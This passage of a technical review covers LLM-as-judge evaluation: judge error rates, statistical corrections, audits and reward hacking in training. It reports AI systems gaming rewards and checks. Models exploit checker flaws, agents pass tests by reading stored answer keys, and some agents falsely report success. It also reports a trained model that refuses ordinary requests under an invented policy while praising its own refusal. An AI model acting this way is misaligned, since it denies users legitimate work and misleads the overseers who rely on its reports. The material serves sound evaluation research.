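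The judge ranked GPT-4o second both times, so it wasn't favouring its own model. One likely cause is that judges tended to accept an agent's account of its own work, so an agent that wrongly reports success more often will get more undeserved passes. For example, Qwen2.5-VL was asked to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this.

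These reversals are based on few tasks. The WebArena percentages are consistent with a set of 78 tasks, which would put GPT-4o seven tasks ahead according to the experts and two behind according to the judge.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis that grouped the same recordings by length. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length itself is the cause, since long runs may also involve harder tasks.

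### The bias from a shared correction

A developer might hope to remove the problem by measuring the judge's error rates once and correcting every model's score with them. Ameur and colleagues derive the error that this leaves in a Rogan–Gladen estimate. They write it for success rates, but it has the same form for harmful ones:

*B = [R × (Se − Se₀) + (1 − R) × (Sp₀ − Sp)] ÷ J₀*

B is the remaining bias, and R is the model's true rate. Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this model, and the subscript 0 marks the values from the calibration set. The first term is the extra harm the judge catches on this model compared with the calibration set, and the second is the extra false alarms. Dividing by J₀ magnifies both.

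Suppose the calibration set mixes the two models, so that the measured sensitivity is 0.75, the specificity is 0.99 and J₀ is 0.74. The new model's bias is 0.04 × (0.6 − 0.75) ÷ 0.74, or −0.8 points, which gives a corrected rate of 3.2%. The old model's bias is +0.6 points, which gives a corrected rate of 3.6%. The corrected rates still rank the models in the wrong order, because the biases differ by 1.4 points and the true rates differ by only 1 point.

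A shared correction cannot fix a wrong ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every raw score and divides the result by the same positive number. This keeps the models in their original order and widens the gaps between them, here from 0.3 points to 0.4.

### An audit that found safety judges near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how much safety judges' errors vary with the model and the test. The team put 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five attack methods. A screening judge graded all the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. The team labelled 2,370 of these and hired people who had passed a ten-question quiz to label the rest.

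The paper reports that 78% of the labelled responses were harmful, but its counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses give 22%, so it appears to have swapped the harmful and harmless percentages. The counts also fit the paper's remark that the lowest harm scores were the most common. If the counts are right, more than three-quarters of the screening judge's flags in the sample were false alarms.

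Four other safety judges then graded a subset of 2,746 responses, in which half the responses for each combination of model and attack were harmful. Three of these judges had accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%. On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so their J values were 0.02, 0.08 and 0.18.

The judge's accuracy also varied with the model being judged. On plain requests with no attack, the HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. If each group had the average size of about 137 responses, the standard error of this 13-point difference is around 6 points. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

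The headline result is weaker evidence about ordinary grading than it seems, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to grade, and kept the harmless responses that a judge is most likely to flag wrongly. Suppose the screening judge wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless responses, and a second judge wrongly flags half of those 500 but only 1% of the rest. The second judge's specificity is 50% on the labelled responses and about 97% overall. People also never labelled the harmful responses that the screening judge missed, so the study's data can't be used to estimate how often it missed them.

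*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports better judge performance on another deliberately difficult sample, of 240 responses. Two people labelled the responses and settled their disagreements. On the 132 they found clearly harmful or clearly safe, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard 102 times. Excluding the 108 ambiguous responses made the judges' task easier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful, so some of the near-chance performance it reports may come from borderline cases.

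The selection doesn't fully account for the effect on rankings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's raw success rate by the share of the judge's flags that people had confirmed. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw rate had the lowest adjusted rate. The adjusted rates count only the harm that the judge caught, so differences in the judge's sensitivity across attacks could still distort the new ranking.

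The team also found 41 requests on which the judges did better, averaging 70%. Testing models only on those would give steadier comparisons but leave out the harms that are hardest for judges to recognise.

### Confident answers in the wrong order

Fiedler tested shared correction on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice exam questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels from Qwen alone, as a developer might reuse labels from an older model.

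The table gives Gemma's estimated accuracy lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last two methods used separate calibration labels for each model.

| Method | Biology (95% interval) | Mathematics (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
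| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Tuned PPI, separate | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, the shared correction made an already wrong estimate of the gap much worse. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38, the judge's J on Qwen's answers, gives −33 points. On Gemma's answers J was only 0.09, so the judge could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

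Tuned PPI correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead. Because J is so low for Gemma, the method gives the judge almost no weight for that model, so its estimate is close to the human-labelled accuracy on the calibration questions. The overestimate therefore probably came from an unlucky split of the questions. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to a similar overestimate, but this isn't independent evidence because the split was the same.

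Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models with an interval, before trusting a shared correction. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference included zero even though the shared estimate was wrong with high confidence.

Comparing only J can also miss a shift in the judge's error rates between models. On engineering questions, Mistral Large rejected 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, a clear difference. It was slightly better at accepting Gemma's right answers, which partly offset this difference in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 20.8 points ahead when the true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore compare the two error rates separately.

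Comparing a judge's error rates on two models takes many labels when harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 2% and 1%, people would have to label about 2,300 harmless responses from each model. A smaller check that finds no difference is weak evidence that the rates are equal.

### Which corrections survive a change of model

Two groups of statisticians seem to disagree about which correction to use here. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because PPI was biased in their simulations whenever the calibration and test sets had different shares of harmful responses. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI for its precision.

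Rogan–Gladen is correct when the judge's error rates are stable, and PPI is correct when the labels come from the population being measured. The next table shows what happens when a developer reuses an old model's labels to evaluate a new one. On the old model, the true rate was 8.75%, and the judge had a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The new model's true rate is 4%.

| What changed with the new model | Raw score | Rogan–Gladen, old labels | PPI, old labels |
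|---|---|---|---|
| Only the true rate | 8.2% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Also the false-positive rate, to 7% | 10.1% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Also the sensitivity, to 0.60 | 7.2% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

In the last row, the sensitivity falls but the false-positive rate stays at 5%. PPI gives the right answer in that row only because the fall in harm and the fall in sensitivity happen to cancel. With a fresh random sample of labeled outputs from the new model, either method's estimates would average 4.0% in every row.

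PPI can't avoid the problem by adopting Rogan–Gladen's assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Fiedler shows that if PPI reuses another model's labels and chooses its weight on the judge to remove the resulting bias, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula. Labels from one model can help evaluate another only by providing estimates of the judge's error rates, and only if that assumption holds.

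Lee and colleagues justify their assumption on the grounds that evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions throughout. Keeping these the same isn't enough when the models write differently, though they also discuss an extension in which errors also depend on features such as length. A developer who claims that one model is safer than another needs labeled outputs from both, because it is risky to assume that either the harmful rate or the judge's error rates stayed the same.

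A judge's error rate can change with the test questions as well as with the model being judged. In *SCOPE* (2026), judges compared pairs of answers and gave a verdict only when their confidence passed a cut-off meant to keep their error rate below 10%. When the cut-off was set using easier questions, the error rate on harder ones rose to as much as 20%. A cut-off set using harder questions was stricter than necessary on easier ones.

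### Cheaper checks on a comparison

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) suggest testing whether an old calibration still works before reusing it. The evaluator calibrates the judge's scores on one model, then obtains trusted labels for a small random sample from each new model. If the labels differ from the calibrated scores on average, the evaluator must recalibrate or decline to report a rate for that model. They stress that the calibration can fail even when the prompts are identical, because the new model may write in a way that the judge over- or underrates.

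In an experiment on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, the calibration carried over to three variants of a model but failed for a fourth, deliberately unhelpful one, whose labels averaged 0.31 below its calibrated scores. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the result shows only that the test can detect when a cheap judge departs from an expensive one. The unhelpful model was also an easy case because the gap was so large. In the example with the 3% and 4% models, the shared correction underestimated the new model's rate by only 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1 point for a sample of 200 labels.

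Using a second judge is cheaper still. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of safety in Bengali, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same 15,822 responses. Claude rated 53.6% of them harmful and Gemini 50.0%, but they ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Rankings therefore don't always reverse when the judge changes. But if both judges miss the same harm in the same model, comparing their grades won't reveal the error.

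A second judge's ratings can also support a claim that a model improved while casting doubt on how much it improved. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), the main judge, Llama Guard, rated the responses to 252 requests unsafe before safety training and safe afterward. A DeepSeek-based judge also rated 246 of the new responses safe, but it rated the old response unsafe and the new one safe in only 146 cases, mainly because it had a higher threshold for calling the old responses unsafe. The check covered only these apparent improvements, not requests where the trained model did worse.

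In theory, an evaluator with three judges can use how often they agree to work out the true rate and each judge's error rates without human labels. This requires that, among responses with the same true label, a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. When Ameur and colleagues made the judges' mistakes more correlated in a simulation, the method's typical error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. The error of an audit in which people labelled 10% of the responses stayed below 1 point.

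### Auditing a random sample from each model

A randomised audit avoids the need to assume anything about the judge. People label some of each model's responses, chosen at random with known probabilities, and the evaluator combines those labels with the judge's verdicts:

1. For every response, the evaluator predicts the probability of harm from the judge's verdict and features such as length.
2. The evaluator gives every response a known chance of being audited, which must be above zero. The chance can be higher for responses whose label is harder to predict.
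3. People label the responses that are drawn, without knowing which model wrote them.
4. For each audited response, the evaluator subtracts the prediction from the human label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and divides the result by the response's chance of being audited.
5. The evaluator adds these corrections to the predictions for all the responses and divides by the number of responses.

Statisticians call this augmented inverse-probability weighting. If every response has the same chance of being audited, it belongs to the same family as PPI.

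Suppose the new model in the opening example gives 100,000 responses and the judge flags 3,360 of them. The evaluator predicts that 70% of flagged responses and 1% of passed ones are harmful, or about 3,318 in total. People audit 10% of the flagged responses and 4% of the passed ones.

- Among 336 flagged responses, they typically find 240 harmful, about 5 more than predicted. Dividing by 0.1 adds 48.
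- Among 3,866 passed responses, they typically find 64 harmful, about 25 more than predicted. Dividing by 0.04 adds 634.

The total is 4,000 harmful responses, or 4%, even though the prediction for passed responses was much too low. The same audit of the old model would typically find only 12 harmful responses among the passed ones and give an estimate of 3%. The estimated gap between the models is 1 percentage point, give or take 0.5. The audits use about 8,400 labels, which cost $42,000 at the earlier illustrative price. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen responses, without the judge, would give a margin of 0.8 points.

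A bad prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the evaluator never uses a response's own label to predict that label. If people also overlook harm in long transcripts, though, the audit will repeat the judge's mistake.

Ameur and colleagues compared these methods on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, repeated 250 times. The shared correction used the exact error rates for the calibration population, so a shortage of labels did not cause its failures.

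| Method | Largest bias for any agent | 95% intervals that contained the truth | Correct ranking of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared correction | 24.5 points | 1.6% | 0 of 250 runs |
| Audit, equal chances | Under 0.3 points | 93.9% | Most runs |
| Audit, chances set by uncertainty | Under 0.3 points | 95.0% | Most runs |

A shared correction keeps the raw order, so it must fail whenever that order is wrong, which makes the zero less surprising. The benchmark shows how bad the failure can be but doesn't measure how common it is. Ameur and colleagues say that tests on real agents with live judges are still needed. The audits also had a typical error of about 2 points in a single run, so they couldn't reliably separate agents closer together than that.

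Evaluators can instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of transcript. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided transcripts into 48 kinds by length, task and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the new agent's transcripts belonged to a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. Even with 4,800 labels, the typical error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points for an audit of 12% of the new agent's transcripts. Harmful responses are usually much rarer than failures, so a safety test would need even more labels for this approach.

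If some kinds of transcript have no labels, the evaluator can report a range. In one example, these kinds made up 20% of an agent's transcripts. Counting them all as failures gave a success rate of 44.5%, and counting them all as successes gave 64.5%. The true rate of 52.5% was within this range. Extrapolating from short transcripts gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

### Reporting ranks that the data support

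Even with good estimates, the order of several models may remain unclear. Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a *rank set* for each model, meaning every rank consistent with the data. One model counts as safer than another only if its whole interval lies below the other's. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that count as safer than it. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number that count as less safe.

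| Model | Interval for the harmful rate | Possible ranks (1 is safest) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% to 2.8% | 1 to 2 |
| B | 2.6% to 3.4% | 1 to 3 |
| C | 3.1% to 4.2% | 2 to 3 |
| D | 5.0% to 6.0% | 4 |

A developer could say that model A is safer than model C, but not that it is safer than model B. The intervals must be wide enough that all four contain the true values at once with 95% probability, so they are wider than four separate 95% intervals. They must also allow for any remaining bias. In 1,000 simulations with the centre of each interval off by 2.5 points, the rank sets always contained the true ranks, while ranking the models by the centres never gave the correct order.

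Related test items can make equally good systems appear to differ. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 programming tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 18.8% of the simulations. Treating the project as the unit of analysis reduced this to 3.5%.

### Checking an audit before it is finished

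Audits take time, so a developer will want to check the results as they arrive. If it stops as soon as an ordinary 95% interval favours the new model, the error rate rises above 5%, because each check is another chance to be misled. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after each of up to 3,000 responses. Ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

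They replace these with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals built to all contain the true rate, however many times the results are checked. One can picture a gambler for each possible value of the harmful rate, who starts with $1 and bets, as the labels come in, that the true rate is something else. The gambler betting against the true rate gets fair bets at best, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. At each look, the interval contains the values whose gamblers haven't yet reached $20.

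In 99.5% of the same 200 audits, the confidence sequence contained the true rate at every look. The developer can therefore stop the audit at any time, or shift it towards transcripts that look more uncertain, without losing the guarantee. But by the end, the intervals were wider on average than ordinary ones, so establishing a small difference between models takes more labels. To compare several models, the evaluator divides the 5% error rate among them, which widens the intervals further.

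The guarantee requires test items drawn independently and a model that doesn't change during the audit. If the developer updates the model partway through, the labels already collected describe the old version, so the audit has to start again.

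## Training and selecting models on judge scores

A judge accurate enough to measure one finished model may be too inaccurate for choosing between checkpoints or for training. The checkpoint with the highest score also tends to be the one the judge overrates most, and training on the scores can make overrating more common.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true harmful rate of 5%, and a perfect judge grades about 475 responses from each. The standard error is then 1 percentage point. The scores will differ by chance, and the lowest will typically be about 3.5%, so the winner will look 1.5 points safer than it is. For *k* equally good checkpoints with independent, normal errors:

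*expected overstatement = standard error × e(k), where e(k) = k ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz*

φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and e(*k*) is the average of the largest of *k* random draws from it.

| Checkpoints compared | Expected overstatement (standard errors) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If the checkpoints answer the same prompts, they share part of the random error, and only the unshared part affects which one scores highest. Selection also weakens a release test, because a test that passes 5% of models exactly at the limit will pass at least one of ten such checkpoints about 40% of the time.

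Selection still helps when the checkpoints' true rates differ. If those rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, equal to the standard error, the winner will look about 2.2 points better than average, and half of that advantage will be real.

Fresh prompts remove the part of the overstatement that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from the judge. Suppose the ten checkpoints are again equally good, but the judge's bias varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The winner's score is then about 1.7 points too low. Grading its answers to fresh prompts with the same judge removes 1.4 points of that error and leaves 0.3.

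With a hundred times as many responses per checkpoint, the winner's score is only about 0.8 points too low, but nearly all of that error comes from the judge and remains after the retest. The developer so also needs people to label a fresh random sample of the winner's responses. This works only once, because a developer that rejects the winner and tries the next checkpoint on the same labels is selecting again.

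*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a selection process that chose judge instructions that didn't work at all. A model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the process kept whichever version came closest to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with placeholder text, so the judge returned no usable ratings and the software filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The process therefore selected the broken version, though anyone who read its instructions would have noticed the placeholder text.

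### The worst of many responses

Some safety tests ask a model the same thing many times and count the prompt as a failure if the judge flags any of the responses. This "worst of N" score is useful because a determined user can also try many times. But false alarms accumulate. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N harmless responses is:

*1 − (1 − false-positive rate)^N*

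| False-positive rate | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

With a false-positive rate of 2% and 100 responses per prompt, a completely harmless model would fail on 87% of prompts. A model that gave harmful responses to one prompt in ten would fail on about 88%, so the two models would get nearly the same score.

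The formula is a poor basis for a correction because real errors are rarely independent. If the judge always wrongly flags the responses to 2% of prompts and never makes a mistake on the others, the false-alarm rate stays at 2% however many responses it grades. Most judges will fall between this case and full independence.

Having people check the flags is safer. A test with 1,000 prompts and 100 responses to each would produce about 2,000 false alarms, which would cost $10,000 to review at the earlier price of $5 a label. Reviewers can move on to the next prompt once they confirm one harmful response.

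Random misses do less damage in these tests than consistent ones. If five of the 100 responses are harmful and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 misses at random, it will catch at least one of them 99% of the time, but it may catch none if it consistently misses that kind of harm.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict can be the reward. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works in four steps:

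1. The model writes several responses to one prompt, often eight.
2. The judge gives each response a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's "advantage".
4. The program makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

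If the judge passes only one response in eight, that response has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.35 for each passing response when seven pass. A harmful response that the judge wrongly passes therefore influences training most on prompts where the model rarely produces a response that deserves to pass.

Youden's index (J) also measures how much of the correct training signal remains despite the judge's errors. Suppose a response earns 1 if judged harmless and 0 if judged harmful. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, harmless responses earn 0.95 on average and harmful ones 0.15, and the difference of 0.80 equals J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training with random reward errors in these terms in *Rate or Fate?*. Their theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

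Most experiments on reward errors have used mathematics, code, medicine or general helpfulness, so applying their results to safety judges takes some inference. A wrong answer that the checker accepts corresponds to a harm that the judge misses in a safety test.

### When noisy rewards do little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write code while deliberately corrupting the rewards. The model's best average score on the true tests was 0.892 when the checker made each kind of mistake 5% of the time, 0.869 at 30%, and 0.781 at 50%.

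The drop from 0.892 to 0.869 is small but may understate the loss. At a 50% error rate, J is zero and the verdicts contain no information, so 0.781 is probably close to what the model could reach without them. If so, errors at 30% remove about a fifth of the benefit of good rewards. Each figure is also the best of about two dozen evaluations, usually from one run, so the selection effect inflates it somewhat.

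Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of reward errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, and in another study random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Slower learning is also a loss if the developer has a fixed training budget.

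Systematic errors can be fairly harmless too, if the model can't learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which incomplete software tests accepted some wrong programs. These wrong acceptances raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed held-out accuracy, and they didn't become more common over 800 steps.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that real errors are often systematic, so they replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered performance by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The two papers tested different kinds of error, though their titles sound contradictory.

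### Errors that a model learns to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained two small models on arithmetic, where a program can check the answers, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Without those added errors, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. One model's accuracy stopped improving at about 64% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". When the accepted word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write what looked like a Python program and then invent its output. "Certainly" did less damage because the model could add it to a correct solution.

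Wrong penalties were easier to avoid. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other padded its answers with repeated English words, which somehow kept the language detector from identifying them as English.

A checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value made more mistakes at the start than one that accepted errors in only one direction, but the one-directional checker led to worse results. A developer who measured only sensitivity and specificity before training could therefore choose the more dangerous judge.

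#### Predicting which flaw comes first

A model can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions into one number:

*exposure = responses per training step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly passes it*

Suppose a judge passes one bad pattern 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, but the model produces the first in one response in 500 and the second in one in 20. With 256 responses per training step, the judge passes an average of 0.46 responses with the first pattern and 3.8 with the second. The model should therefore learn the second pattern first, even though the judge is better at catching it.

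Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges. The bad patterns included a lone bracket and the words "Thought process:" with no solution. The model exploited a flaw in 12 runs, and in each of them the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the flaws by the judge's error rate alone identified the first one in six runs, and ranking them by the model's habits alone did so in two. All 12 runs used hard problems, on which the model rarely earned rewards honestly.

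One judge was exploited more often than another, even though it was more accurate on the model's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). Those answers rarely contained the patterns that fooled it, so its accuracy on them did not reveal the weakness.

The team had to plant the patterns through earlier fine-tuning because the original model almost never produced them. Without this fine-tuning, they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. Their results show which flaw a model is likely to find first, but not how often a model would find one in ordinary training.

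### When the score rises and quality falls

The standard account of over-optimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimised a model against one reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer) and used another, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. As optimisation continued, the training score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They fitted these curves:

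*choosing the best of n responses: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)*

*reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)*

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. The constant α reflects the early gains and β reflects how quickly they erode, and each method has its own values. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, choosing the best of *n* helps until *d* reaches 2.5, at about 1,400 responses. Beyond that it makes things worse, and the whole gain is gone by the time *d* reaches 5.

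Recent experiments with LLM judges show the same rise and fall. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and its verdicts set the reward. Some runs used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and others a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models not used in training graded the results.

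Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92%. During training with the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Part of the rise with the weak judge could be because the model had already met the easy criteria and had fewer real improvements left to make.

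Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, are better evidence that quality fell. The score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact timing could vary.

Even with the strong judge, when the panel's models compared medical answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers over the trained model's on 78% of prompts. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. The judge applied the rubric fairly well, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

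Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to the reward in eight training runs to see when the model would start exploiting it. The bias was a bonus for features such as particular words or self-praise. The model exploited the bonus in six runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, it apparently produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn it. Because exploitation can start late, a short trial run without it is weak evidence that a longer run will be safe.

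### Held-out judges

A held-out judge grades the model but never supplies its reward. Held-out prompts are no substitute for one, because although they can show that a model has memorised its training examples, the training judge will make the same mistakes on them as on the training prompts. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score on test prompts was highest at or very near the last checkpoint, even where the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

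The panel's success is good evidence for held-out judges, but these judges can fail badly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from small judges and had a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, grade the results. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the familiar pattern appeared whatever their size, with the training score reaching its maximum while the larger judge's score fell.

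Both scores rose with small judges that reasoned before scoring. The team then read 100 outputs from one of the models trained with these judges, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Changing the larger judge's instructions to target this trick did not stop it from working.

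The larger judge wasn't fully independent, because the small judges had learned from its scores and reasoning. But GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also preferred this model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Reading 100 outputs revealed what both of these strong judges had missed. A safety judge might be even easier to fool in this way, since many count every refusal as safe.

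A general benchmark can also miss the problem. In one of the runs by Wang and colleagues, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test when trained with a bonus for self-praise, compared with 33.3 without the bonus. But the bonus raised its score from 8.5 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where another model picks the better answer.

### Repairing the reward

Developers can also try to make the judge harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single loophole raises the score every time. This increased the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. That judge could have its own flaws, so humans need to confirm the gain.

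Fixing a judge's known flaws helps, but other flaws remain. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge on the phrases that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but newly discovered phrases still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one pattern in four runs, and the model exploited another pattern in each run.

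### Human labels during training

Egashira and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for periodic checks. They replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. A perfect check every ten steps fixed most of the damage in runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required one every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the pattern that fooled the flawed checker.

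The perfect checker was a program. If people supplied the rewards instead, at $5 per label, checking every tenth step of a 500-step run would take 12,800 labels and cost $64,000. Checking every second step would cost $320,000.

Using human labels to monitor training is much cheaper. At each of ten checkpoints, people could label 200 random responses that the judge had passed, for a total of $10,000. If the harmful share of these responses rose from 2% to 10%, people would find about 20 harmful responses instead of about 4, which would be a clear warning. The responses must come from the current checkpoint, because training changes which mistakes the judge makes. A sample of 200 would usually miss a harm that occurs in one response in 1,000, so the targeted searches described earlier would still be necessary.

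The case for monitoring with people is partly indirect, because most of these experiments used programs or stronger judges as the standard. The fake refusals show that a small human sample can catch an obvious failure, but not how well it would catch a subtle one.

### When to stop

Stopping when the training judge's score levels off doesn't work if that score keeps rising while quality falls. Limiting how far the model may move from its starting point may not be reliable either. Gao and colleagues found that penalising this distance gave no measurable improvement in the gold score for a given distance, and Liu and colleagues found that such a penalty did not prevent over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that the best stopping distance must depend on how many human comparisons went into the reward, so a fixed limit borrowed from another project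 could be wrong.

A better rule is to stop when an independent measure of quality stops improving. In the weak-judge medical run, stopping at the HealthBench peak would have preserved the quarter of the gain that was later lost. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns the criteria. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, and its correlation with that score was between 0.91 and 0.97. This comparison used no human labels, so it is evidence that the signal tracks the panel's scores but doesn't show whether it tracks human judgments.

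Picking the peak from a series of checkpoints is another selection. The chosen checkpoint still needs a fresh test.

### Anthropic's guidance on improving against an evaluation

*Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026), which Anthropic published on 28 September 2026, gives advice on this problem. "Hillclimbing" means making repeated changes and keeping those that raise a score. The advice is for developers who build applications on Claude, but the same statistical problems arise in training. Martin recommends making one change at a time, keeping a held-out set of examples to catch overfitting, choosing a judge that isn't the model under test, and preferring rubrics made of checkable claims to 1-to-5 ratings.

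Making one change at a time shows which change affected the score, but it doesn't prevent selection bias. A developer who tries 50 useless changes on the same examples and keeps each one that beats the best score so far could end up more than two standard errors ahead by luck.

A held-out set can reveal overfitting to the working examples. Wahi gives a warning when the score on the working examples rises but the held-out score doesn't. This rule is sensible, but the test suites had only 9 to 100 cases, so one changed verdict could trigger or prevent the warning. The held-out set also stops being independent if the developer keeps using its score to choose changes.

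Using a separate judge avoids the most obvious form of self-preference, though two models can still make the same errors. Martin also warns that files left over from an earlier trial can give an agent the answers. Wahi saw agents pass every case after reading stored answer keys, when their true success rate was 68%.

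## Errors that human labels do not reveal

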